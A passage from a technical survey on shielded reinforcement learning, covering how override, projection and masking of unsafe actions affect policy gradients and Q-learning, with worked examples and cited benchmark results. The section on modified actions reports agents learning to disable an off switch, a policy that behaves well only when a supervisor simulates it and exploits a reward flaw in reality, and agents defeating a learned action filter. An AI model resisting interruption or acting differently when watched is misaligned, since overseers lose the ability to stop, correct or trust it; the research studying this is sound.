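An off-policy method can learn from the executed action because its update concerns only that action's consequences. If the robot goes east and receives a reward of 1, this is valid evidence about going east, whether the agent or the shield chose that move. On-policy methods such as PPO also depend on how often the policy chooses each action, so they need data from the current policy.

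For example, suppose the policy proposes south with probability 0.5, north with 0.1 and east with 0.4. The shield replaces south with north. Going north leads to a return of 0.6 and going east to 0.8. The robot therefore goes north 60 per cent of the time, and its expected return is

$$0.6\times 0.6+0.4\times 0.8=0.68.$$

North is 0.08 below this average and east is 0.12 above it. Suppose also that the policy has one adjustable score for each action, and a higher score makes that action more probable. The average change to each score is then proportional to the action's frequency in the data multiplied by its return minus the average return.

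| Action | Change if the agent records proposals | Change if it records executed actions |
|---|---|---|
| South | −0.040 | 0 |
| North | −0.008 | −0.048 |
| East | +0.048 | +0.048 |

The first column is the true gradient of the expected return. In the second, the moves that south caused are attributed entirely to north, so north's score falls six times as fast as it should. South's score doesn't change, even though the policy proposes south half the time.

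The error can be worse with continuous actions. Suppose the policy draws a speed from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.9 metres per second and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the shield reduces it to 0.4. The executed speed is five standard deviations below the mean. The policy-gradient formula multiplies the advantage (how much better or worse the result was than expected) by

$$\frac{0.4-0.9}{0.1^2}=-50.$$

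For a proposal one standard deviation from the mean, the factor would be only 10 or −10. The update can also be in the wrong direction, because a worse-than-expected result moves the mean away from 0.4 and further into the unsafe range.

Krasowski and colleagues found that recording executed actions clearly harmed PPO in their tests, and they recommend the practice only for off-policy methods. They expect more harm with replacement than with projection, because a replacement action tends to differ more from the proposed one and the policy is less likely to have chosen it.

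Gros and colleagues derive the correct policy gradient for projection. For a policy that chooses at random, it is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;A(s,a^\varphi)\big],$$

where $J$ is the expected return and $A$ is the advantage under the projected policy. The formula uses the probability of the proposed action but the advantage of the executed one. The agent therefore needs to record both.

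The algorithm could not use the probability of the executed action here, because projection maps many proposals to the same action. In the speed example, nearly all the probability falls on exactly 0.4, so the executed speed has no ordinary probability density, and the algorithm has no log-density to differentiate.

The proof avoids this by first using a slightly softened projection, which maps different proposals to different executed actions just inside the boundary. The density of the executed action then equals the density of the proposal times a factor for how much the projection stretches or compresses the range of actions. This factor doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, so it disappears from the gradient. The formula remains valid as the softened projection approaches the real one.

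Some policies always propose the same action in a given state. For these, Gros and colleagues add a correction matrix $M$:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(s)\,M(s)\,\nabla_a A(s,a^\varphi)\big].$$

The matrix accounts for how the executed action responds to a change in the proposal. Suppose the robot controls its speed and steering, and the shield has reduced its speed to the limit of 0.4. A slightly higher or lower proposed speed would make no difference, but a change in steering would still reach the wheels. In this case,

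$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the critic estimates that the return would rise by 3 per unit of speed and 2 per unit of steering, the corrected update uses only the 2 for steering. Without the matrix, the update would also change the proposed speed, as if the robot could drive faster, and the gradient would generally be biased.

The paper's only experiment, a small two-dimensional simulation of the random-policy case, illustrates the method but doesn't compare it with an uncorrected one. Krasowski and colleagues consider it unclear whether such corrections are necessary in practice or an override penalty is enough.

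### Which algorithms ignore overrides

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study what different algorithms eventually learn if something keeps changing the agent's actions. It could be a shield, a human supervisor or a damaged motor. They call their model a modified-action Markov decision process. It adds one function to the usual definition:

$$P_A(a\mid\pi,s),$$

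the probability that the environment receives action $a$ in state $s$ if the agent's policy is $\pi$. Without any modification, this is just $\pi(a\mid s)$. In the example with three actions, the policy proposes south, north and east with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the shield turns these into 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

The function can depend on the whole policy, not just the action proposed in the current state, so the model also covers a supervisor who inspects the agent's neural network before letting it act.

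Langlois and Everitt assume that the agent records executed actions. They compare Q-learning, two versions of SARSA and evolution strategies. Evolution strategies vary the policy and keep the changes that increase total reward.

SARSA needs two versions because an override creates two possible "next actions". Virtual SARSA uses an action drawn from the agent's policy, while empirical SARSA uses the one the environment receives. Suppose the estimates in the next cell are 12 for south, 10 for east and 6 for north. The robot's policy is to go south there, but a supervisor sends it north. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the three algorithms calculate different values for the move into that cell.

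| Algorithm | Estimate it uses for the next cell | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 12, the highest | 11.8 |
| Virtual SARSA | 12, for the action the policy chooses | 11.8 |
| Empirical SARSA | 6, for the executed action | 6.4 |

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual SARSA converge to the action values of the original environment, as if nothing overrode the agent's actions. Empirical SARSA learns to avoid states where an override would reduce its reward, but it ignores the possibility of an override when choosing its current action. It may also fail to converge, because its equations sometimes have no solution. Evolution strategies optimize total reward directly, so they account for every effect that overrides have on it.

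These results show that whether an algorithm adapts to modified actions depends on the quantity its updates estimate. This corrects an earlier explanation. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) found that SARSA adapts to modified actions and Q-learning ignores them, and suggested that this was because SARSA is on-policy and Q-learning is off-policy. But virtual SARSA is also on-policy, and it ignores modifications just as Q-learning does.

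The Q-learning result generalizes earlier work on interruptions. According to Langlois and Everitt, *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) showed that Q-learning ignores interruptions that temporarily replace the agent's policy with a fixed one. A modified version of SARSA called Safe SARSA also ignores them, though ordinary SARSA doesn't. Algorithms that ignore interruptions are useful if people want to stop a robot now and then without teaching it to avoid being stopped.

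The convergence proofs for Q-learning and virtual SARSA require the agent to keep trying every action in every state. This can be possible with occasional interruptions, but not with a shield that always blocks south. The agent never finds out what south would do, so its estimate for south can stay at 12 instead of converging to the true value. Q-learning still ignores the shield in this case, but it doesn't learn the best policy for the original environment.

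### When adapting is a problem

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms on a task with a flawed reward. The agent first chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality. It can then complete the task or exploit the flaw. Completing the task earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in the simulation, the supervisor aborts the real attempt and the agent receives a penalty of 3. The environment reverses the agent's choice between simulation and reality one time in ten.

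Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The last column follows from the rules of the task.

| Algorithm | First choice | In the simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual SARSA | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical SARSA | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
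| Evolution strategies | reality | completes | exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task honestly would earn a reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies earned more by producing a policy that behaves well only in the simulation, so the supervisor lets it exploit the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual SARSA arguably preferable here despite their low reward, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

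Two further tests used simplified versions of tasks from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In the first, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent disables its off switch. In the second, the agent can pick up a bottle of whisky for a small reward, but this makes many of its later actions random. Agents trained with Q-learning or virtual SARSA left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Those trained with empirical SARSA or evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. No algorithm did what a designer would want in both tasks, because each either accounted for modified actions in both or ignored them in both.

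The designer can change this by choosing which action to record in the learning tuple. If Q-learning records the action that the agent chose before the whisky took effect, the randomness becomes part of the environment, and the agent can learn to avoid the bottle. In the off-switch task, the designer can still record executed actions so that the agent ignores the interruptions. This method works if the modification depends only on the state and what the policy does in that state, as it does with an ordinary shield. It would not work for the supervisor who simulates the policy in other states.

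An agent that accounts for a shield may also learn to get around it. This is harmless if the robot takes a route where the shield forbids fewer moves. But if unsafe behaviour earns reward, the agent can earn more by finding unsafe actions that the shield fails to block. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2018) in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned action filter.

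### Depending on the shield

An agent that records its proposals learns what happens when it proposes an action with the shield on. In the first example, south and east were both worth 10, so the robot had no reason to prefer east. If it chooses between them at random with the shield off, it has a $0.5^{15}$ chance, or about 1 in 33,000, of making fifteen moves along the lava without turning south.

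Relying on the shield may even be easier for the agent to learn than safe behaviour. Suppose a car has to reach a stop line quickly, and its shield brakes at the last safe moment. The agent could learn to brake at exactly that moment, which takes careful timing, or it could propose full throttle everywhere and let the shield brake. Both policies lead to the same executed actions and the same return, but the second is much simpler to learn and would drive the car over the line if the shield were removed.

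Recording only executed actions doesn't solve this problem. The robot whose estimate for south stays at 12 also drives into the lava as soon as the shield is off, because it has never experienced the result. In both cases, the shield prevented the accidents that an unshielded agent would have learned from.

Dependence on the shield does not reduce the return as long as the shield stays on and works correctly. But a dependent agent provides no protection if the shield fails, or if the shield's model leaves out a hazard that the agent could have learned to avoid. Dependence is also a problem if people use the shield only for training. Langlois and Everitt give the example of a supervisor who keeps an autonomous car on the road during training but not afterwards, and say that the car's policy should not learn to rely on this help.

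An override penalty gives the agent a reason to avoid unsafe proposals even though it never experiences their real consequences. In the first example, the penalty lowers the value of proposing south from 10 to 8, so the robot prefers east and would still choose it without the shield.

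## Lost gradients when unsafe actions are projected

With continuous actions, a shield may project many different unsafe proposals onto the same safe action. These proposals all earn the same reward, so a small change to one of them doesn't affect the reward. The agent then can't tell which proposals are better, even if it records them correctly.

### Many proposals, one executed action

A projecting shield executes the verified action that is closest to the proposal:

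$$\Phi(s,a)=\arg\min_{\tilde a\in A_\varphi(s)}\tfrac12\,\|\tilde a-a\|^2.$$

If the verified set is convex, there is exactly one such action. For example, suppose an action is a single number, the safe actions lie between −1 and 1, and the shield can verify all of them. Suppose also that an episode lasts one step and executing action $e$ earns a reward of $1-(e-0.5)^2$, so the best action is 0.5.

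| Proposed action | Executed action | Reward | Slope of the reward at the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.91 | −0.6 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. It is a problem for algorithms such as TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), whose deterministic policy always proposes the same action in a given state, apart from added exploration noise. TD3 improves the policy by moving each proposal in the direction that raises the critic's estimate, so a proposal of 0.8 moves down towards 0.5. The slope of the estimate is zero at 2, so a proposal of 2 stays there and the agent keeps earning 0.75 instead of 1.

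When actions have several dimensions, the agent loses only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set. In the earlier example of a robot whose shield reduced its speed, the agent could still learn to steer better, but not to slow down. If the proposed steering also exceeded its limit, the shield would project the action onto a corner of the safe set, and the agent could learn neither.

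Aliasing does no harm if the projection already gives the best safe action. If the reward in the example peaked at 3 instead of 0.5, the best safe action would be 1, and an agent that proposed 2 would execute 1.

### Where the slope disappears

Designers can treat the projection as part of the environment or as part of the policy. The gradient is lost in both cases, but at different points in the calculation.

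If the projection is part of the environment, the critic learns the value of proposed actions. An accurate critic assigns 0.75 to every proposed action above 1, so its estimate is flat there. Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic.

If the projection belongs to the policy, it forms the last layer of the policy's neural network, and the critic learns only the value of executed actions. At the executed action 1, the critic's slope is −1, which correctly indicates that a smaller action would be better. But the algorithm has to multiply this slope by the effect that the proposal has on the executed action. For a proposal of 2, that effect is zero:

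$$\frac{dQ}{da}=\underbrace{Q'(\Phi(a))}_{-1}\times\underbrace{\Phi'(a)}_{0}=0.$$

With several dimensions, $\Phi'$ is a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian. Software for such differentiable layers obtains it by differentiating the equations that the solution of the projection problem must satisfy. For a single linear limit whose perpendicular direction is the unit vector $n$, the Jacobian of an overridden proposal is

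$$\Phi'=I-nn^{\top}.$$

This matrix is rank-deficient, so it maps some changes in the proposal to zero. The correction that Gros and colleagues derived is the same kind of matrix. It removes the bias from the gradient, but the unbiased gradient of a flat function is still zero.

Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021) called this the zero-gradient problem in *Escaping from Zero Gradient* and measured it in a simulated bike-sharing system with five stations. Their agent used OptLayer, an early differentiable projection layer, and learned almost nothing. The gradient with respect to the executed action was never zero, but the gradient with respect to the proposed action was close to zero most of the time, so the projection layer was the cause.

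Markgraf and colleagues illustrate both cases with a simulated quadrotor in one fixed state. They trained a critic on random actions and then updated a single proposed action 50 times. Without a shield, the proposal reached the best action, which was also safe. With the projection in the environment, the proposal stayed outside the safe set, and its projection was not the best safe action. With the projection in the policy, the proposal made no progress perpendicular to the boundary. In a second illustration, where the best unrestricted action was unsafe, the proposal got stuck at a corner of the safe set when the projection was in the policy.

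### Same optimum, different updates

According to Markgraf and colleagues' equivalence theorem, both arrangements have the same best achievable return because both follow the same steps, from state to proposed action to executed action to reward and next state. As in the proof by Oh and colleagues, an agent in the shielded environment can carry out any safe policy by proposing that policy's actions, so no safe policy can earn more than the best policy for that environment.

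The theorem doesn't say whether an algorithm will find the optimum. But for one group of algorithms, Markgraf and colleagues prove that even the individual updates are identical. These algorithms use a policy that chooses at random and a critic that estimates only the value of states. An example is A2C (advantage actor-critic). In its simplest form, it calculates the advantage of an action as

$$r+\gamma V(s')-V(s).$$

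Suppose the agent proposes action 2, the shield executes action 1 instead, the reward is 0.75, and the episode ends. If the critic's estimate for the state is 0.70, the advantage is 0.75 − 0.70 = 0.05. This calculation uses neither action, so the advantage is the same wherever the projection is placed. Both versions multiply it by the same term for the probability of the proposed action. If they start with the same weights and receive the same data, their weights therefore match after every update.

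Random proposals also give the agent some chance of discovering that safe actions are better. With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, about 2.3 per cent of proposals fall below 1 and can earn more than 0.75. With a mean of 5, almost none do. Randomness therefore helps only if the policy is already fairly close to the safe set.

With deterministic policies, the two arrangements lead to different updates because the critic takes an action as an input. The critic learns from both safe and unsafe proposals in the environment version but only from executed actions in the policy version, where its estimates for unsafe actions are therefore meaningless.

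### Three remedies

The usual remedy in the environment version is to subtract a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions:

$$r_{\text{new}}=r-w\,\|a-\Phi(s,a)\|^2.$$

With a weight $w$ of 0.1, proposing 2 costs 0.1 and proposing 5 costs 1.6. Above 1, the slope is now

$$-2w(a-1),$$

which is −0.2 at a proposal of 2 and −0.8 at 5. Both proposals therefore move back towards the safe set. A constant penalty would leave the slope at zero, because it would cost the same at 2 as at 5.

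A reward penalty cannot solve the problem in the policy version, because the Jacobian still multiplies the critic's slope by zero. Earlier work therefore added the squared distance directly to the policy loss. At a proposal of 2, this term has the same effect as the penalty, a pull of −0.2.

However, the extra loss covers only the current step. Suppose that executing 1 leads to a state where the agent proposes 3, while executing 0.9 leads to one where its proposal is safe. With the same weight, the proposal of 3 would be penalized by 0.4. For an agent with a reward penalty and a discount factor of 0.9, this lowers the discounted return from executing 1 by a further 0.36, which the extra policy loss does not include.

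Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic to include such costs in the policy version. It is a second network that learns the expected sum of future penalties for each proposal. The policy update combines the two critics:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\pi^{\perp}\,\nabla_{a^\varphi}Q(s,a^\varphi)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\pi\,\nabla_a Q^{\text{pen}}(s,a)\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy before the projection and $\pi^\perp$ is the policy after it. The first term includes the Jacobian and can disappear, but the second acts directly on the proposal.

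### Crossing the boundary

In the one-dimensional example, all three remedies weaken as the proposal approaches the safe set. The pull is −0.2 at 2, −0.02 at 1.1 and zero at 1. With a step size of 1, each update removes 20 per cent of the remaining distance. Starting from 2, the proposal is at 1.8 after one update and 1.01 after twenty, but it never gets inside the safe set. A larger weight makes it approach faster, but the pull still falls to zero at the boundary.

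Only the current penalty contributes to the slope. Whether the agent proposes 1.5, 2 or 5, the shield executes 1, so what happens afterwards is the same, including any future penalties.

The exact gradient can't move the proposal into the safe set, but noise in the updates could. So could an update for a different state, since a neural network uses the same weights for all states. Once the proposal is even slightly inside the safe set, the task reward has a slope of about −1, which moves the proposal further towards 0.5.

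It could also be an error in the critic. The true value has a sharp bend at 1, with a slope of −1 just inside and zero just outside, but neural networks tend to round off sharp bends. Suppose the critic's estimate for each proposal is the average of the true values within 0.2 of it. The slope at 1 is then

$$\frac{0.75-0.91}{0.4}=-0.4.$$

The imperfect critic's gradient is about −0.23 at 1.1, more than ten times as strong as the penalty's gradient there, but it is still zero at 2. The penalty can therefore move a distant proposal close to the boundary, and the critic can then move it inside.

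Markgraf and colleagues likewise point out that an imperfect critic may reduce the problem in the environment version. However, its errors could also push a proposal away from the safe set. Critic errors cannot help in the policy version, because the software calculates the Jacobian from the projection itself.

Their illustrations fit this explanation. The proposal stopped at the boundary of the safe set with the extra policy loss but moved inside the set with the penalty critic. Markgraf and colleagues emphasize that the penalty critic includes long-term consequences, but these are equal for all proposals with the same projection. A more likely reason is that the algorithm calculates the extra loss exactly, while the penalty critic is a neural network and may still have a slight slope at the boundary.

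### Experiments with both arrangements

Markgraf and colleagues then compared the methods on four simulated tasks:

- **Pendulum:** keep a pendulum upright.
- **Quadrotor:** hold a position in a vertical plane despite random disturbances.
- **Navigation:** steer a point-shaped robot around three obstacles to a goal, with at least one obstacle always in the way.
- **Energy:** control a building's battery and heat pump to save electricity while keeping the indoor temperature near a set point.

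In the pendulum and quadrotor tasks, the best action is often well inside the safe set. In the navigation task, the best action is usually unsafe, so the best safe action tends to lie on the boundary. In the energy task, where the best action lies depends on whether temperature or cost matters more at the time.

The researchers trained each version seven times, tested each trained agent on ten random seeds, and tried penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The table shows the mean return with TD3 and, in brackets, the mean number of overrides. For each remedy, the figures are for the penalty weight with the highest mean return. Less negative returns are better.

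| TD3 version | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Navigation | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment, no remedy | −11.5 (0.01) | −49.4 (194) | −34.2 (84) | −16.1 (17) |
| Environment, reward penalty | −13.2 (0.03) | −42.8 (46) | −32.7 (80) | −18.7 (3) |
| Policy, no remedy | −10.5 (4) | −66.3 (200) | −51.3 (82) | −26.5 (23) |
| Policy, extra loss | −8.1 (1) | −49.3 (193) | −26.1 (44) | −13.6 (16) |
| Policy, penalty critic | −7.5 (17) | −44.3 (135) | −31.0 (43) | −12.6 (12) |

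Without a remedy, the environment version did much better than the policy version in every task except the pendulum. Several training runs failed to converge, all of them with the policy version. Markgraf and colleagues take this as support for their theory that aliasing always affects the Jacobian but flattens the critic fully only if the critic is accurate. But they did not measure the critic's errors, so the experiments don't show how much those errors helped.

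Both remedies for the policy version improved its return in all four tasks. The penalty critic did better than the extra loss except in the navigation task, where moving a proposal to the boundary is often enough. In the paper's statistical tests, at least one of the two remedies always matched or outperformed the environment version with a penalty.

The quadrotor results also fit the explanation about the boundary. If episodes lasted 200 steps, as the largest override counts suggest, the intervention rate in the policy version was still 96 per cent with the extra loss, although the return rose from −66.3 to −49.3. The proposals had apparently improved without moving inside the safe set. The intervention rate was 67 per cent with the penalty critic and 23 per cent with the reward penalty. It was 97 per cent in the environment version without a remedy, so critic error alone rarely brought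 the proposals inside the safe set. In the navigation task, however, the extra loss roughly halved the number of overrides, so it can sometimes bring proposals inside.

The table favours the remedies somewhat, because each had four chances to produce a good result. The results also varied a lot. In the quadrotor task, for instance, the return with a reward penalty had a standard deviation of 11.8, almost twice the improvement from adding the penalty.

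With A2C, the two arrangements gave identical results when there was no remedy, as the theory predicts.

| A2C version | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Navigation | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either arrangement, no remedy | −177.1 (170) | −66.1 (200) | −19.5 (57) | −14.1 (17) |
| Environment, reward penalty | −24.6 (0.5) | −50.3 (64) | −22.0 (66) | −13.4 (2) |
| Policy, extra loss | −7.1 (12) | −58.6 (198) | −24.8 (44) | – |

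The pendulum results show that a random policy does not prevent serious aliasing. Markgraf and colleagues conclude that with A2C, penalties usually work better than the extra loss, but the pendulum is a large exception. In the navigation task, A2C did best without any remedy.

The penalty critic should give the same results as a reward penalty with A2C, and it did in three tasks. In the energy task, the published figures differ slightly, with best returns of −13.0 and −13.4. The published results for the extra loss in that task are identical to those for TD3, presumably because of a copying error, so the table omits them.

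With TD3, the policy version took 3.6 to 12.5 times as long to train as the environment version. The difference was smallest in the navigation task, where the shield only has to check whether an action lies in a given set. In the other tasks, it has to check that every state the system might reach next is safe.

### An earlier comparison on robot control

*Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) had already compared 13 versions of TD3 and soft actor-critic on simulated robots, with ten training runs each. The constraints were known limits on torque or motor power, so the shield did not have to predict future danger.

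The comparison includes a common but flawed baseline, in which the critic learns from executed actions while the policy update ignores the projection. If the agent proposes an action of 2, the policy update uses the critic's slope at 2, although the critic has never learned from an action above 1. With a torque limit on a two-jointed arm, this baseline had an average reward of −4.65, compared with 17.81 when the critic learned from proposals instead.

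Differentiable layers were so slow on the larger robots that the researchers used only small batches of data to test them. The table shows average rewards from those runs, which all used TD3 and a limit on motor power.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed baseline | 4,108 | 3,166 | 2,138 |
| Critic learns from proposals | 5,826 | 3,193 | 3,409 |
| Critic learns from proposals, with penalty | 6,787 | 3,247 | 3,767 |
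| Differentiable layer | 7,053 | 3,154 | 2,837 |
| Differentiable layer, with penalty | 7,306 | 3,290 | 3,292 |
| Frank–Wolfe method | 5,984 | 3,041 | 3,644 |
| Radial squashing | 7,387 | 3,221 | 4,013 |

With a penalty, neither arrangement is clearly better. The differentiable layer did better on HalfCheetah, the critic that learned from proposals did better on Walker2d, and the two were almost equal on Hopper. Kasaura and colleagues recommend letting the critic learn from proposals, especially with a penalty, because it is simple and fast. Markgraf and colleagues agree that this is a strong baseline, but their results give more reason to consider a differentiable layer with a suitable remedy.

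Kasaura and colleagues used a penalty proportional to the size of the constraint violation, not its square. In the one-dimensional example, subtracting a penalty of $0.1\,(a-1)$ gives a slope of −0.1 at every proposal above 1, even close to the boundary. Unlike the squared penalty, it can therefore move a proposal across the boundary without noise or critic error.

### Avoiding the flat region

Lin and colleagues designed the Frank–Wolfe method in the table to avoid differentiating the projection. The method first projects the proposal and finds the critic's slope at the executed action. It then chooses a safe reference action slightly further in the direction of improvement and moves the proposal towards it.

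For a proposal of 2 in the example, the executed action is 1 and the slope there is −1, so the furthest safe action in the direction of improvement is −1. With a Frank–Wolfe step size of 0.05, the reference action is

$$1+0.05\times(-1-1)=0.9.$$

Because this target is inside the safe set, the pull does not vanish at the boundary.

In a HalfCheetah test over five training runs, Lin and colleagues' Frank–Wolfe method scored 6,513, compared with 2,747 for a projection baseline and 1,399 for OptLayer. But the projection baseline was flawed because its critic learned only from executed actions. In Kasaura and colleagues' HalfCheetah tests, which used the same limit and larger batches, the Frank–Wolfe method scored 6,213, while TD3 scored 8,255 just by letting the critic learn from proposed actions. The Frank–Wolfe method did well on the two-jointed arm, but was slower and no better on most of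 the other tasks.

Radial squashing, proposed by Kasaura and colleagues, replaces the projection with a smooth function that shrinks every proposal towards the centre of the safe set. In the example, this function is the hyperbolic tangent, $\tanh(a)$, which turns 1.5 into 0.905 and 2 into 0.964. Different proposals therefore lead to different executed actions. The slope is never zero, but it falls to 0.07 at a proposal of 2 and 0.0002 at 5. The function also changes safe proposals, so the agent must propose about 0.55 to execute 0.5. With soft actor-critic, radial squashing did poorly under two of the arm's torque limits, and Kasaura and colleagues could not explain why.

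More recent work tries to make projection faster or the remedies less sensitive to their settings. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) addresses a related problem, learning from recorded examples. According to the paper, adding a weighted safety loss to the task loss makes the result sensitive to the weight, so its method alternates between improving the task and moving proposals towards their projections. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) approximates the safety limit near the proposal by a linear one, so a formula can replace the optimization problem that slows down differentiable layers. However, projection onto a linear limit has the Jacobian $I-nn^{\top}$ whenever the shield intervenes, so the gradient perpendicular to the limit is still lost.

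## Masking unsafe actions before the agent chooses

Masking avoids the lost gradients of projection, because the agent chooses only from verified actions and the environment always receives its choice.

### Discrete actions

When the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, its policy network usually gives each action a score $z_a$, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

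$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

A mask sets the probability of every unverified action to zero and divides the other probabilities by their total:

$$\pi_m(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{b\in A_\varphi(s)}\pi(b\mid s)}\quad\text{for } a\in A_\varphi(s).$$

Suppose the robot beside the lava can go south, east or north, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, and south is unsafe. The last row of the table shows what happens if a shield instead replaces south with a random safe action.

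| | South | East | North |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Masking | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Random safe replacement | 0 | 0.577 | 0.423 |

With masking, the robot is still 2.7 times as likely to go east as north. Random replacement brings the two probabilities closer together, so the robot explores more and relies less on what it has learned.

If the shield can't verify any action, the total in the formula is zero, so the masked policy is undefined. Pranger and Könighofer's pre-shield allows the least risky actions in such states.

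### Using the same mask in the update

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) proves that policy gradients remain valid under masking. Implementations typically replace the logit of a masked action with a large negative number, such as $-10^8$, before applying the softmax. The mask either leaves each logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked policy is differentiable too, and the policy gradient theorem applies to it. The proof doesn't depend on why an action is masked, so it also covers unsafe actions.

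However, the algorithm must use the masked probabilities both to choose actions and to compute the update. Suppose the robot goes east. The table shows the gradient of the log-probability of east with respect to each logit. The algorithm multiplies this gradient by the advantage.

| Probabilities in the update | South | East | North |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 0 | +0.269 | −0.269 |
| Unmasked | −0.665 | +0.755 | −0.090 |

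The first row is correct for the policy that chose the action. The second row is for a different policy, which would have moved south two times out of three.

This mistake can make the robot prefer one of two equally good moves. Suppose east and north both lead to a return 1 higher than the critic expected. With masked probabilities, the average change to every logit is zero, because neither move is better than the other. With unmasked probabilities, the average changes are −0.665 for south, +0.486 for east and +0.179 for north, so east becomes more likely even though it is no better than north.

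If the critic were exact, the average advantage would be zero, and the errors from using unmasked probabilities in a basic policy-gradient update would cancel out on average. That may be why agents trained with this mistake can still learn. But PPO also reuses each batch of data for several updates and limits how much the probabilities of the recorded actions can change. With unmasked probabilities, this limit applies to the wrong policy. When Huang and Ontañón applied the mask only while the agent was acting, and not during updates, the policy changed much more between updates than with correct masking.

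### Q-learning over allowed actions

A masked Q-learning agent explores, acts and updates using only allowed actions. Krasowski and colleagues give the update target as

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'\in A_\varphi(s')}Q(s',a').$$

The agent can't correct its estimate for an action it never executes, so taking the maximum over all actions can make it choose a worse route. Suppose the robot reaches a fork where neither move earns an immediate reward, and the discount factor is 0.9. The left branch leads to a cell beside the lava. The best allowed action there is worth 10, but the table still contains an initial guess of 12 for the masked action, south. The right branch leads to a cell whose best action is worth 11.

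| Maximum over | Value of going left | Value of going right |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed actions | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| All actions | 10.8 | 9.9 |

With the second target, the robot goes left every time because of an estimated value that it can never obtain. If the agent uses a neural network instead of a table, learning about other actions and states can change the estimate for south, but the agent still gets no evidence about south itself.

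The same problem arises with continuous actions, where the agent can't list every allowed action. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) draws $N$ actions from close to those of a known safe policy and replaces the maximum with

$$\lambda\ln\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{Q(s',a_i)/\lambda}\right).$$

The result is close to the highest sampled value when $\lambda$ is small and moves toward the average as $\lambda$ grows. For two actions worth 10 and 6, it is 9.3 if $\lambda=1$ and approaches 8 for large $\lambda$. The method samples actions by adding normally distributed noise to the safe policy's action, so the values of actions far from it have almost no influence on the target. But some samples may fall outside the safe set if the safe policy's action is near the set's boundary.

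### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón compared masks with penalties in µRTS, a small real-time strategy game. The agent earned a reward of 1 each time its worker harvested a resource and another 1 each time the worker brought one back to base. To act, the agent first had to select a square containing one of its units. Usually only two squares were valid, so a random selection was valid 12.5 per cent of the time on a 4-by-4 map but only 0.35 per cent of the time on a 24-by-24 map.

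All agents used PPO for 500,000 steps, with four training runs per setting. The mask covered only two of the eight parts of an action, the unit to command and the target to attack, so the agent could still make other kinds of invalid choices. The researchers tried penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for invalid actions. The table shows the average return over the last ten episodes and, in brackets, the share of training needed to reach a return of 40.

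| Map | Masking | Best penalty | Mask only while acting | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 (9%) | 40.0 (14%) | 59.6 (12%) | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 (11%) | 0.5 | 40.0 (14%) | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 (11%) | 1.0 | 40.0 (31%) | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 (18%) | 0.5 | 38.5 (49%) | 17.4 |

No penalty worked on the three larger maps, where most of the penalized agents learned to select valid units but still collected almost nothing. Even on the smallest map, agents given a penalty of 1 earned nothing, and Huang and Ontañón suggest that such a large penalty discouraged exploration. Masking only while acting worked better than the theory might suggest. It led to the highest return on the smallest map, because the agent learned to fetch extra resources from the other side, but on the largest map it took more than twice as long as correct masking.

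*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the poor results without masks. An agent that learns to avoid an action where it is invalid may also stop using it where it is valid. Suppose the robot receives a penalty for moving south in every cell beside the lava, but it must move south to enter the charging bay at the end of the row. Because the network uses the same weights for all cells, each penalty also makes the robot less likely to move south at the charging bay. By the time it gets there, it may almost never try moving south.

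For a simplified network whose features don't change during training, Zabounidis and colleagues prove that the probability of such an action in a state the agent has not yet visited is at most

$$\frac{e^{-K}}{n},$$

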